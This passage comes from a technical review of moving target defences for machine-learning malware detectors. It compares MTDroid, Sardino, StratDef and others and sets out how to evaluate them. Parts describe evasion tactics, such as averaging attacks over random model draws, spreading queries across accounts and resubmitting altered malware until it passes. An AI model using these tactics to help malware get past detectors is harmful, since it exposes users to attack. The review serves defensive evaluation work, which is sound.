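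Ryan and colleagues suggest replacing models one at a time, so that some renewal continues under pressure, and generating them much faster. A defender could also train new models on a separate computer, but Song and colleagues preferred to train on the device because an attacker might intercept or alter models sent over the internet. MTDeep and StratDef can't freeze in this way because they switch among existing models.

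## Does replacing or hardening the models work better than switching between them?

A flood of queries can't freeze a fixed pool of models, but attackers can study the pool for as long as they like. Ryan and colleagues consider this a decisive weakness for small networked devices, which an attacker can buy or capture and take apart. They therefore leave switching defences out of the detailed part of their review and recommend building new models during operation.

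### The case for new models

The four defences in the review that replace their models are Morphence, DeepMTD, its successor Sardino, and MTDroid. Only MTDroid was designed for malware detection. The review contains no experiments, so its preference is based on reasoning and on the designers' own results.

The test by Rashid and Such comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, StratDef, which switches between models, generally withstood surrogate attacks better than Morphence and DeepMTD. But StratDef also had the most varied pool of models, and DeepMTD may never have renewed its own, so switching may not explain the difference.

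The case for renewal also depends on the old models revealing little about the new ones, but Morphence's new pools stopped only about 21% of old adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. If every later pool stopped the same share of the examples that still worked, an example would last for nearly five pools on average (1/0.21). Regularly replacing models with similar ones can therefore protect less than keeping a fixed pool of very different models.

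### MTDroid: seven kinds of model and a vote

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MTDroid*, combined replacement with variety in a detector for Android malware. It works as follows:

1. MTDroid trains seven types of model, including a decision tree, a support vector machine and several neural networks, each on a different subset of the data.
2. It trains several variants of each type. The training data for the variants include random batches in which half of the malware carries adversarial changes.
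3. It ranks the variants of each type by F1 and keeps the best, with at least one from every type.
4. The chosen models classify each app by majority vote.
5. After a series of queries or too many failures, MTDroid retrains everything in the background. It mixes newly received apps into the old data and divides the result into new subsets.

Each renewal requires training 70 candidates, ten variants of each of the seven types. F1 measures how well a variant recognises malware, but not whether it misclassifies different apps from the others, so most of the variety has to come from the seven types and their separate data.

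Zhou and colleagues used parts of DREBIN, AndroZoo and CICMalDroid 2020, another collection of Android apps. They counted an app as malware if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. They report that MTDroid withstood a wide range of attacks better than the leading earlier methods on all three datasets. Ryan and colleagues note that as the number of variants rose from one to ten, robustness increased but accuracy on unaltered apps fell.

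MTDroid's overall result doesn't show how much replacing the models contributed, because voting and adversarial training can both help even if the models are never replaced. MTDroid is static between renewals, and query attacks on the earlier defences usually needed about 100 queries, so it would have to retrain all its models very quickly to interrupt such an attack.

Ryan and colleagues also doubt that the renewal would work in production. A detector can't count its failures because it can't identify the malware it has missed. The design also doesn't specify who labels the new apps before they enter the training data. If MTDroid used its own verdicts as labels, a disguised torch app that got through would be labelled benign, and the next models would learn to accept similar apps. An attacker could submit such apps on purpose to weaken the detector with each renewal.

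Another doubt is whether the adversarially altered apps in MTDroid's training data still work. Ryan and colleagues could not establish whether MTDroid checks this. If it doesn't, some of its training effort goes into recognising malware that nobody could run.

### Sardino: new networks in milliseconds

DeepMTD took 45 minutes to train 20 road-sign networks. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) removed this delay by training a generator in advance. The generator is a neural network that turns 256 random numbers into all the weights of an image classifier, and different random numbers give a different classifier.

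Sardino generates each classifier in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 135 seconds of training in DeepMTD. It can produce 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds and use a new set for every camera frame. As in DeepMTD, the classifiers vote, and the picture goes to a human if they disagree too much.

To train the generator, Song and colleagues minimise

L + e^(−V),

where L is the average classification error of the generated networks and V is the variance of their weights. The second term shrinks as the weights become more varied. Meanwhile, another network learns to alter pictures so that they fool the generated networks, and the generator has to cope with those pictures too. However, varied weights don't guarantee varied weaknesses. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, changes the list of weights without changing any of the network's answers.

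In one test, the attacker had the training data and built adversarial examples against a single surrogate model. With about 2% of ordinary road signs sent to a human, Sardino stopped 96.3% of FGSM examples and 97.5% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. A single network with adversarial training stopped 35.7% and 25%, respectively. These figures assume the human never makes a mistake.

An attacker who obtained the exact set of classifiers in use succeeded 52% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on ordinary signs. An attacker who had only the generator, and built attacks against other classifiers made with it, succeeded much less often. But in the Google experiments, attackers largely overcame the secrecy of a retrained model by using more surrogate models, and a stolen Sardino generator can produce about 10,000 of these a second.

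As with DeepMTD, replacing the classifiers changes few verdicts because the verdict is decided by vote. If an altered picture fools 30% of the classifiers the generator can produce, it has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling a majority of 100 randomly generated ones.

Sardino reaches its top speed by not checking the accuracy of new classifiers. Checking a set of 100 takes 7.2 seconds, during which a camera at 25 frames per second records 180 frames. On road signs, skipping the check seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Among 100,000 generated networks, accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained in the usual way.

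Skipping the check would be riskier for a malware detector, where a rise of one percentage point in false positives could mean thousands of harmless programs blocked. But a malware detector doesn't need new models 25 times a second. If it answers ten queries a second, renewing the models every 7.2 seconds means renewing them every 72 queries. That is soon enough to interrupt a typical query attack, but it doesn't undo the changes already made to the malware.

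Song and colleagues tested Sardino only on images, with small networks. For a detector that uses 58,975 features, as in the DREBIN tests, even a first layer of 64 neurons would need almost 3.8 million weights. The generator also produces networks of a single architecture, so it can't supply the mix of trees, forests and other models that StratDef uses. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless see a practical advantage for small devices, because the vendor could send them an updated generator and they wouldn't have to store training data.

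*Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) expands the number of available classifiers combinatorially, which is another way to add variety with few resources. In its network-intrusion test, accuracy under attack rose from zero to between 90% and 95%. As with the hardware detectors, though, a vast number of combinations doesn't guarantee as many different weaknesses.

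### A different model on every device

A vendor can also vary the models between devices. In DeepMTD, each car trains its own student models. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, instead trained a set of "adversarially disjoint" models together, so that an attack on one would seldom work on another. Each device then receives one at random.

For each pair of models i and j, the training includes the penalty

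max(Lᵢ(x + ε∇Lⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0),

where Lᵢ(x) is model i's error on picture x, and ∇Lⱼ is the direction of change that increases model j's error fastest. The number ε sets the size of the step. The penalty is zero if a step that harms model j doesn't harm model i. A second version of the penalty covers attacks that change every pixel by a similar amount.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested sets of three to eight disjoint models on CIFAR-10. With eight models, PGD examples made for one model always fooled it, but the other seven classified 89.9% of them correctly. The average accuracy over the set was therefore (0 + 7 × 89.9)/8 = 78.7%. Three models trained separately with adversarial training averaged 54.5%. The disjoint models were also more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 93.5% versus 85.2%.

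This protection disappears if the attacker obtains every model in the set. In a set of four, examples made to fool three of the models fooled all three, but the fourth still classified 96.9% of them correctly. Examples made to fool all four models fooled each one almost every time.

If each device carries one of eight models at random, an attacker has to buy

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

devices on average to obtain all eight. That is a modest expense if the devices are cheap. More models would raise the cost, but Abdelnabi and Fritz found it difficult to train more than five together using every pair at each step. They had to sample three models at a time instead.

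Per-device models limit how far an attack spreads, but they don't protect a device that the attacker can query directly, because its model is fixed and the attacker can test it until something gets through. If the resulting malware fools only that model, it should work on about one device in eight. Abdelnabi and Fritz also suggest that a vendor could hold some models back and release them as replacements when attackers start to defeat the current ones.

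Ryan and colleagues found only one moving target defence designed to protect small networked devices against adversarial examples, an image-recognition system called EI-MTD. It puts a small model on each device, and a central scheduler chooses which device classifies each picture. Ryan and colleagues object that if every picture has to travel over the network, the models might as well run in the cloud, where they could be larger and stronger.

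### Does routine retraining already provide movement?

Vendors have to retrain malware detectors anyway, because malware changes. In the Windows data used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the preceding month of data. A detector that gets a new model every month resembles a defence that replaces its models slowly.

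Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a detector that converts each program into an image. It learns from older labelled programs and a few new ones, adjusting its internal features so that the two groups look alike. They simulated five monthly updates in 2024. Each time, they combined the same data from March to May with 500 programs from the latest month, then tested the detector on malware from the following month.

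The experiments used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD requires full access to the model and slightly changes the values in the image. MalGuise alters the program itself by redirecting function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect. It uses the detector's malware score to search for the best calls to redirect, so the attacker needs more than a yes-or-no verdict but doesn't need access to the model itself.

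They compared nine versions of the detector: the ordinary one, six trained against PGD and two trained against MalGuise. The table shows five of them. Evasion rates are averages for malware that all nine versions detected before the attack, and the PGD column gives results for the stronger of two settings.

| Training against attacks | Evasion by PGD | Evasion by MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Time per update |
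|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, new data only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 hours |
| PGD, old and new data | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, new data only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, old and new data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Monthly retraining alone left every new model fully vulnerable to PGD. This is a worst case, because PGD changed the image without producing a working program. MalGuise, a more realistic attack, succeeded much less often, but Li and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to the image-based network, which tends to ignore small local changes. MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time.

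Hardening helped only against the attack used in training. The versions trained against MalGuise remained defenceless against PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Hardening also reduced accuracy, most when Li and colleagues added MalGuise examples made from the old data.

They attacked each month's model directly, so they didn't measure whether malware made to evade one month's model also evades the next, which is the test that matters for a moving target defence. Two features of the update schedule suggest that it would offer little protection. Each update keeps about 3,000 old malware samples in the training data and adds only 500 new programs, so successive models probably have much in common. At ten queries a second, an attacker could also submit about 26 million queries in the month between updates.

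### Training the detector and the attacker in turn

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, also retrained a detector repeatedly, but did so before deployment and in response to attacks. They first trained a random forest and attacked it with MAB-Malware, a tool that learns which changes to a Windows program are most likely to work. They added the successful samples to the training data with the label "malware", retrained the forest and attacked it again. If D is the original data and Aᵢ the set of samples that evaded model i, the next model is

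fᵢ₊₁ = Train(D ∪ A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵢ).

The table compares the result with no hardening and with a single round of adversarial training.

| Malware family | Evasion without hardening | Average queries needed | Evasion after one round | Evasion after repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 16 | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 31 | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 16 | 90.00% | 0% |

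One round barely helped against DCRat, because the attacker found other changes that worked. The attacks stopped working after three rounds, each of which produced 155 new adversarial samples. Accuracy on unaltered programs didn't fall for any of the families.

These results are excellent, but the experiment was small. Jurečková and colleagues used 500 programs per family, half of them malware, and trained a separate detector for each family. The percentages correspond to about 50 malware samples per test, so 1.89% is a single sample. Even with no successes in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The same tool also carried out the attacks in both training and testing. Li and colleagues found that protection against one kind of attack didn't carry over to another, so a different tool might evade the detectors much more often.

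### Features that an attacker can only increase

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tried to rule out whole classes of attack. Their detector uses features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, and a model whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. Let φ(P) be the features of program P and f the model. If an attacker can turn P into P′, then

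φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

If the detector flags the original, it must also flag every altered version. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a model of this kind with suitably processed features.

Model A doesn't have this property, because three of its weights are negative. Setting those weights to zero would leave the torch app's score at 2.5 however many harmless features the attacker added. But the score of a genuine messaging app with permission to send texts and the address of a weather service would rise from −1.5 to 0, and model A would flag it. Retraining could reduce the false alarms, but there would still be no feature that could lower a program's score as evidence that it is benign.

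Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs that are difficult to reduce without the source code, such as the number of imported functions. They compared these features with EMBER, a standard set of thousands of features. They ran eight black-box attacks against each model, using 200 malware samples that the model had detected and a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The last column gives the share of samples for which every attack failed.

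| Features | Model | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees whose score can't fall | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Boosted trees whose score can't fall | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features that attacks reduced | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

The restricted model didn't help with EMBER, because an attacker can lower the values of many EMBER features. For example, some are proportions, and adding text lowers the proportion of any byte that the text doesn't contain. With the 40 chosen features, the restricted model withstood every attack but became much worse at distinguishing malware from benign programs. An ordinary random forest on well-chosen features balanced robustness and accuracy better, but its robustness wasn't guaranteed.

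ERDALT is a neural network that learns to combine features so that attacks don't reduce the combined value. For example, if attackers replace one function call with an equivalent, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT withstood 96% of the attacks with an AUC of 93.0%. It must learn from examples of attacks, so it may fail against changes that those examples don't include.

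Rashid and Such let attackers on Windows add features but not remove them. Under that rule, a model whose score can't fall when features are added would defeat both the surrogate attacks and the query attacks on any malware it already detected. None of the moving defences guarantees this. But the guarantee covers only changes the defender listed. Malware authors with the source code can remove imported functions, and the Android rules let attackers remove API calls.

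### Using hardened models in a moving defence

A defence can both harden its models and switch between them. StratDef, Morphence and MTDroid all include some adversarially trained models. But when one model is already hard to fool, choosing at random between it and a weaker one can easily work worse than using the stronger model alone. Under the condition that Dbouk and Shanbhag derived for two models, a detector that fails on 2% of malware can gain from adding a second only if the second fails on less than 4%.

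Li and colleagues' results show the problem for a defender who had both the version trained against PGD on old and new data and the version trained against MalGuise on new data only. The last two rows of the table give upper limits calculated from the two versions' average evasion rates.

| Way of using the two models | Evasion by PGD | Evasion by MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Always the PGD-trained model | 12.1% | 10.2% |
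| Always the MalGuise-trained model | 100% | 5.1% |
| Either model, with equal chances | At most 56.1% | At most 7.7% |
| Alarm if either model flags the program | At most 12.1% | At most 5.1% |

A PGD attacker can always fool the second model, so a random draw would let at least half of the malware through. Li and colleagues propose the rule in the last row for future work. The rule still needs testing because it could raise more false alarms and an attacker might combine both kinds of change.

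Hardening may be more useful to a defence that replaces its models, because it can prolong an attack until the replacement happens. MAB-Malware needed only 16 to 31 queries on average against the ordinary forests, far fewer than the 1,000 Morphence allows before replacing its models. Against the hardened detector for Strab, the one successful sample took 3,118 queries. A defence that replaced its models every 1,000 queries would do so three times during an attack that long, and each replacement could undo some of the attacker's progress if the new models had different weaknesses.

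The defender could also run the attacks in the laboratory and train each new generation of models on the samples that evaded the previous one. This would avoid MTDroid's labelling problem, because the defender would already know that every altered sample was malware.

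## What should an evaluation of a moving defence require?

Rashid and Such showed that attackers can often evade moving malware detectors, but they didn't test attackers who knew how the defences worked, and they didn't run StratDef's models one at a time with the movement switched off. An evaluation needs both tests to separate the protection that comes from movement from the protection that comes from good models.

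### Movement switched on and off

MTDeep and DeepMTD hardly moved in practice, so an evaluation should measure movement, not assume it. One simple measure is the chance that two queries in a row return different verdicts on the same program. If a program gets through with probability q, that chance is

2q(1 − q),

which is 32% if q is 0.2 and zero if q is 0 or 1. The tester should average it over altered malware, because models seldom disagree about ordinary programs. For a replacing defence, the tester should also compare verdicts before and after each replacement and state how often replacements happen. Rashid and Such meet this requirement only in part. They submitted programs repeatedly, but give no renewal interval for DeepMTD.

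The next step is to attack the defence with its movement switched off. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to common mistakes in testing, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend fixing the defence's randomness at one value for this attack. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester restores the randomness gradually and checks that attacks succeed less often. Lucas and colleagues studied a defence that adds random noise to a picture and then nudges the picture towards the training data. A version with the randomness fixed was almost exactly as robust, so the defence's protection didn't come from its randomness.

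With a switching defence, the tester can draw one model, keep it, and repeat the test for every model in the pool. For some attacks the average result is known in advance. Suppose an attacker prepares a set of samples without querying the defence, and model i lets through a share eᵢ of them. If the defence uses model i with probability pᵢ, the share that gets through on the first try is on average

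Σ pᵢeᵢ.

A defender who draws a model once and keeps it gets the same average. Movement can matter only if the attacker would prepare different samples for a fixed model or submits a sample more than once.

StratDef had one of its best results against the gray-box surrogate attack on Windows programs. The attacker made no queries while preparing the samples, and none of them got past StratDef. Every model that StratDef used regularly must therefore have stopped practically all of them, and any of those models would have done about as well alone.

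The voting defences, which use StratDef's models without movement, are only a partial control because voting also changes how the defence uses the models to classify a sample. Majority voting let through fewer than ten samples in the same attack, which also suggests that the protection comes from the models rather than the movement.

A fixed detector is also easier to examine thoroughly. Lucas and colleagues propose systematically searching part of the input space for anything that fools it. The torch app is small enough to search completely, because the attacker can combine only five changes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions, including the original. Model B misses 8 of them, and model A misses the same 8 plus 9 more. Switching between A and B therefore catches no version that B alone would miss, and sometimes lets through the other 9, which B would catch. A real detector has too many features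 for a complete search, but a tester could try every combination of the 15 most useful changes, which gives 32,768 versions.

### An attacker who knows the design

Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep only a small secret, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The secrets of the moving defences meet these conditions to varying degrees:

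| Secret | Easy to replace? | Hard to extract through queries? |
|---|---|---|
| The next random draw in MTDeep or StratDef | Yes, each query gets a new one | Yes |
| Morphence's query budget | Yes, it is only a setting | No, Rashid and Such estimated it |
| StratDef's probabilities | Only within what suits the pool | No, repeated submissions give them away |
| The students' weights in DeepMTD or Morphence | No, new students need training | Partly, since a surrogate may be close enough |

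An evaluation should therefore give the attacker everything except the random draws, and test separately what happens if the weights stay secret.

Rashid and Such tested only against attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this practice. Carlini and Wagner used such attackers in an earlier study, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. They later discouraged researchers from citing that study to justify the practice.

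Attacks that succeeded without full knowledge of the defence would presumably also succeed with it, so the high evasion rates stand. The low rates are weaker evidence, because a better-informed attacker might have done better. Rashid and Such designed their surrogate attack with moving defences in mind, but it doesn't use the defence's actual models, probabilities or query budget.

Applying a standard set of strong attacks isn't enough either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

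Three of the 13 defences combined several models, as moving defences do. One trained its networks to differ in how they scored the wrong answers, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% just by making the attack's steps three times as large. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, repeating the attack from different starting points lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack lowered it to zero. Another defence trained each network on a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Training models to differ therefore does not prove that they fail on different inputs.

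Designers of a moving defence can run such tests themselves, as Martin, Fan and colleagues did in *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (2021). Their defence combined a varied pool of neural networks with random changes to the inputs and random choices of output. They found that an attacker with full access could bypass the random outputs completely by attacking a non-random surrogate. They also found that their networks were too similar, and concluded that defending against black-box attackers depends crucially on attacks not transferring between models.

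The US standards institute NIST summarises the case for adaptive attacks in its current guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The guide lists three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, and moving target defences aren't among them. The three are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that certain changes can't alter a model's answer.

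Real attackers may use cruder methods. NIST (2025) describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. An evaluation should include such attacks, but stopping them doesn't show that a defence can withstand more sophisticated ones.

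### Attacks that average over the draws

A sample that fools one model may fail when the defence draws another, so an informed attacker looks for changes that work on average. The usual method, called expectation over transformation, estimates the slope of a random model's output from several draws:

average slope ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is the model as it behaves in draw i and ∇fᵢ(x) shows how its output responds to small changes in the input x. The torch app needs only simple averages, because its two models are linear:

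| Change | Reduces A's score by | Reduces B's score by | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the call that reads the identity number | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Hide the server's address | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Add the weather service's address | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Add the permission to vibrate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Add the wallpaper call | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker who targets only model A can hide the server's address and add the weather service's. The app then scores −0.5 on A but 1.5 on B, so it gets through only when the detector picks A. An attacker who uses the averages makes the top three changes, one more than the first attacker, and the app evades both models with scores of −1.5 on A and −0.5 on B.

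*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applies this idea to random image classifiers. Its main attack averages 20 gradients at every step, and its query attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries. The paper reports the mean and spread of five runs. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that averaging can still miss successful attacks on random ensembles, so an evaluation also needs an attack like their ARC, which works through the models one by one.

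The same paper leaves out an attack called FAB when testing random defences. FAB stops on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a slight variation in the classifier can make the attack fail. The malware query attack by Rashid and Such has a similar weakness, because it stops at the first "benign" verdict. This may be why samples that had evaded StratDef on AndroZoo evaded it only about half the time when resubmitted.

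An informed attacker could keep adding benign features until a sample passed 20 times in a row. A sample that gets through half the time has less than a one in a million chance of passing that check, and one that gets through 90% of the time has a 12% chance. The check ends at the first rejection, so it takes few queries for weak samples, with an average of two for a sample that gets through half the time.

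A tester must also check that the attack ran for long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. The black-box query attack evaded StratDef on DREBIN only about 20% of the time with a limit of 500 queries, so a test at 1,000 would be useful. Carlini and colleagues also warn that random models often defeat query attacks that would work on fixed ones, which is another reason to attack each model separately.

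### What to count

The evasion rate in the surrogate tests leaves out malware that failed to fool the surrogates. This can distort comparisons between defences, because a black-box attacker trains different surrogates for each defence and therefore ends up with different samples. Suppose an attacker alters 200 malware samples for each of two defences:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that fool the surrogates | 100 | 20 |
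| Of those, samples that evade the defence | 50 | 16 |
| Evasion rate among samples that fool the surrogates | 50% | 80% |
| Evasion rate among all 200 samples | 25% | 8% |

Defence 2 looks worse by the usual measure but lets through less malware. An evaluation should report both rates.

The evasion rate also depends on how often the attacker may try. If sample x gets through a random draw with probability q(x), the share of N samples that succeed at least once in k tries is

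F(k) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − q(x))ᵏ].

This applies the formula for repeated tries to each sample before averaging. The tester should report F(1), F(10) and perhaps F(100). For a replacing defence, the tester should also report the share of successful samples that still work after one, two and more replacements. Rashid and Such report the average repeat evasion rate, which isn't enough to work out F(k), and they didn't test whether samples still work after a replacement.

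When several attacks are available, Carlini and colleagues recommend using the most successful one for each sample. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the malware, their average evasion rate is 50%, but an attacker who can use both evades detection on every sample.

The tester should add up the attacker's queries across all accounts. An attacker who needs 100 queries can send five from each of 20 accounts and stay below a limit of ten per account. The total should include queries used to discover the defence's settings. The tester should also state how much other traffic the detector handled, since that traffic can trigger replacements too.

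The evaluation should also measure how accurately an outsider can estimate each setting after a given number of queries. The reconnaissance test on Morphence is only a start, because it used a single sample.

The number of malware samples limits what a comparison can show. With the 230 samples that Rashid and Such used for Windows, a measured evasion rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Small differences between defences may therefore be due to chance.

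### Programs from the right period, in realistic proportions

Rashid and Such split each dataset at random, using 64% of the programs for training, 16% for tuning and 20% for testing. A detector in use has to recognise programs that appear after its training. With a random split of AndroZoo, a detector can be trained on an app from December 2018 and tested on one from January 2017, so its training data may include later relatives of the malware in the test set.

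The random split also helps the black-box attacker, who trains surrogates on programs from the same collection as the defender's. This makes the surrogates more like the target than they might otherwise be. The two effects partly offset each other, and it's hard to say which is larger.

The age of the data is another problem. DREBIN dates from 2014, and even the AndroZoo apps are about eight years old. Rashid and Such acknowledge that the shortage of current public datasets limits what studies like theirs can conclude. They cite *TESSERACT* (2019), on spatial and temporal bias in malware experiments, and Arp and colleagues (2022), on the difficulty of sampling programs as they occur in practice.

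A better test would train the defence on older programs and attack it with newer ones. For a replacing defence, the test also needs a single model for comparison, which the defender retrains on the same dates with the same new data. Otherwise, the benefit of fresh data could be mistaken for a benefit of movement. Li and colleagues come closer to this with monthly updates, but they studied one detector at a time, not a moving defence.

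The proportions of benign and malicious programs also matter. Rashid and Such used equal numbers of each, although DREBIN has 123,453 benign apps and only 5,560 malicious ones. The table shows how the proportions affect a detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign programs.

| Share of programs that are malware | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the tests | 95% |
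| 10.4%, as in the full AndroZoo selection | 69% |
| 4.3%, as in the full DREBIN collection | 46% |
| 1% | 16% |

Accuracy depends directly on these proportions, but evasion rates don't, because they count only malware. All four moving defences were at least 90% accurate without an attack. A detector tested on equal numbers of malicious and benign programs can reach 90% if it catches all the malware but also flags one in five benign programs.

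### Programs that still work

Each attack in the evaluation should produce a program that runs and does harm. NIST credits Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) with defining evasion in terms of real programs and building feasible adversarial examples for Android. It also notes that turning a changed feature list into a program is hard.

Rashid and Such worked only with feature lists. They argue that an attacker could carry out their changes on real programs. This is plausible, but each change may have side effects on other features, and their tests don't include those. Their rules for Android are also slightly unclear. The text says attackers can't remove anything listed in the app's manifest, while the accompanying table lets them remove application components, which are part of the manifest. (Renaming a component may count as removing the old one.)

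Attacks on feature lists are still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort. The tester can then rebuild the successful samples as real programs, run them in isolation and count only those that still do harm. Success rates can differ greatly between feature lists and real programs. In tests by Li and colleagues, PGD on the input features succeeded far more often against the ordinary detector than MalGuise did with real programs.

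### Equal false alarms and several builds

A fair test would adjust each defence to the same low false positive rate (the share of benign programs it wrongly flags) before measuring evasion, because a defence that flags more programs of every kind will also stop more attacks. Veto voting was among the most robust defences in the central study, but it raised many false alarms, so its results aren't directly comparable with StratDef's. Li and colleagues tested their detector at three false positive rates.

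Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many benign programs. If a detector flags none of n benign programs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 benign programs with no false alarms. In the false-alarm tests by Rashid and Such, a run of 1,000 queries contained between 50 and 450 benign programs.

The tester should also build the whole defence several times, because training is partly random. This matters most when the defence replaces its models. Suppose attacks evade four pools 20% of the time and a fifth 90% of the time. The average is 34%, but an attacker who waits for the fifth pool succeeds 90% of the time. Rashid and Such don't report how much their results vary between separately built pools.

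An evaluation should measure the overhead of running the defence, such as the time needed to train new pools under heavy traffic. Rashid and Such acknowledge that the efficiency of moving defences needs more study.

Finally, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code and trained models. In 2018, some members of that team spent five times as long rebuilding a group of defences as attacking them. A moving defence has more parts to rebuild, so its designers should also publish the random seeds and a record of which model answered each query.

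### Five recommendations from the central study

Rashid and Such end their study with five recommendations for designers. The evidence for them varies:

1. Designers should check that the defence moves in practice. The results for MTDeep and DeepMTD clearly justify the check. Rashid and Such also believe that too little movement made these defences easier to evade, but both used only neural networks, which could be the real reason. Veto voting doesn't move at all and was often hard to evade.
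2. The models should be as different as possible and come from several families. StratDef's results support this, as does the lack of variety that Martin and colleagues found in their own pool. But no test changed the variety of models while keeping everything else the same, and majority voting did poorly against query attacks with the same varied models as StratDef.
3. Movement shouldn't depend only on users' behaviour. Rashid and Such showed that an attacker can estimate Morphence's query budget, but they didn't test a version that moves by the clock or at random. Morphence actually did slightly better against query attacks than the other moving defences.
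4. Designers should assume that settings will leak. This agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle, and the estimate of Morphence's budget shows that the risk is real. The study didn't measure how much the leaked budget would help an attacker.
5. A moving defence should work with a system that can detect attacks. The central study didn't test such a system. The best evidence is from the separate MalProtect tests, where the monitor probably provided most of the protection.

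Rashid and Such believe the recommendations apply in any domain, though they tested only malware detectors. They write that they don't recommend randomisation, but they suggest random timing and random choice of models as options. They may mean randomising a model's inputs or outputs, as Martin and colleagues did.

### A report card for an invented defence

Suppose a company builds a detector with five models. For each query, the detector picks one at random with equal probability, and the company replaces all five every 500 queries. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

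The testers know the design and have copies of the current models, but can't predict the draws. They alter 1,000 malware samples, check that all of them still work, and count how many of the five models each one fools:

| Models fooled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 400 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 450 |

On the first try, the expected number of samples that get through is

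40 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.8 + 450 = 528.

The testers then compare the moving defence with two versions that don't move. One draws a single model at the start and keeps it, with results averaged over the five possible models. The other takes a majority vote.

| Measure | Moving defence | One model, kept | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign programs flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
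| Chance that two queries give different verdicts on an altered sample | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Evasion on the first try, same 1,000 samples | 52.8% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Evasion on the first try, samples made for that version | 52.8% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Evasion within ten tries, samples made for that version | 59.6% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| First-try evasion across five separate builds, same samples | 48–59% | 48–59% | 47–60% |
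| Successful samples that work again before a replacement | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful samples that work again after a replacement | 88% | No replacement | No replacement |
| Query attacks that succeed within 200 queries, all accounts combined | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Median queries in a successful attack | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Queries needed to estimate the replacement interval to within 10% | 6,000 | No replacement | No replacement |
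| Models run per program | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Training time per day | 12 hours | None | None |

An unhardened model lets through 95% of such samples. If the company compared its defence only with that model, it could report that moving target defence cut evasion by 42 percentage points. But using one of the five models all the time would have cut it by 39 points. Movement accounts for the other 3 points against an attacker with one try, and it raises evasion by about 4 points for an attacker with ten.

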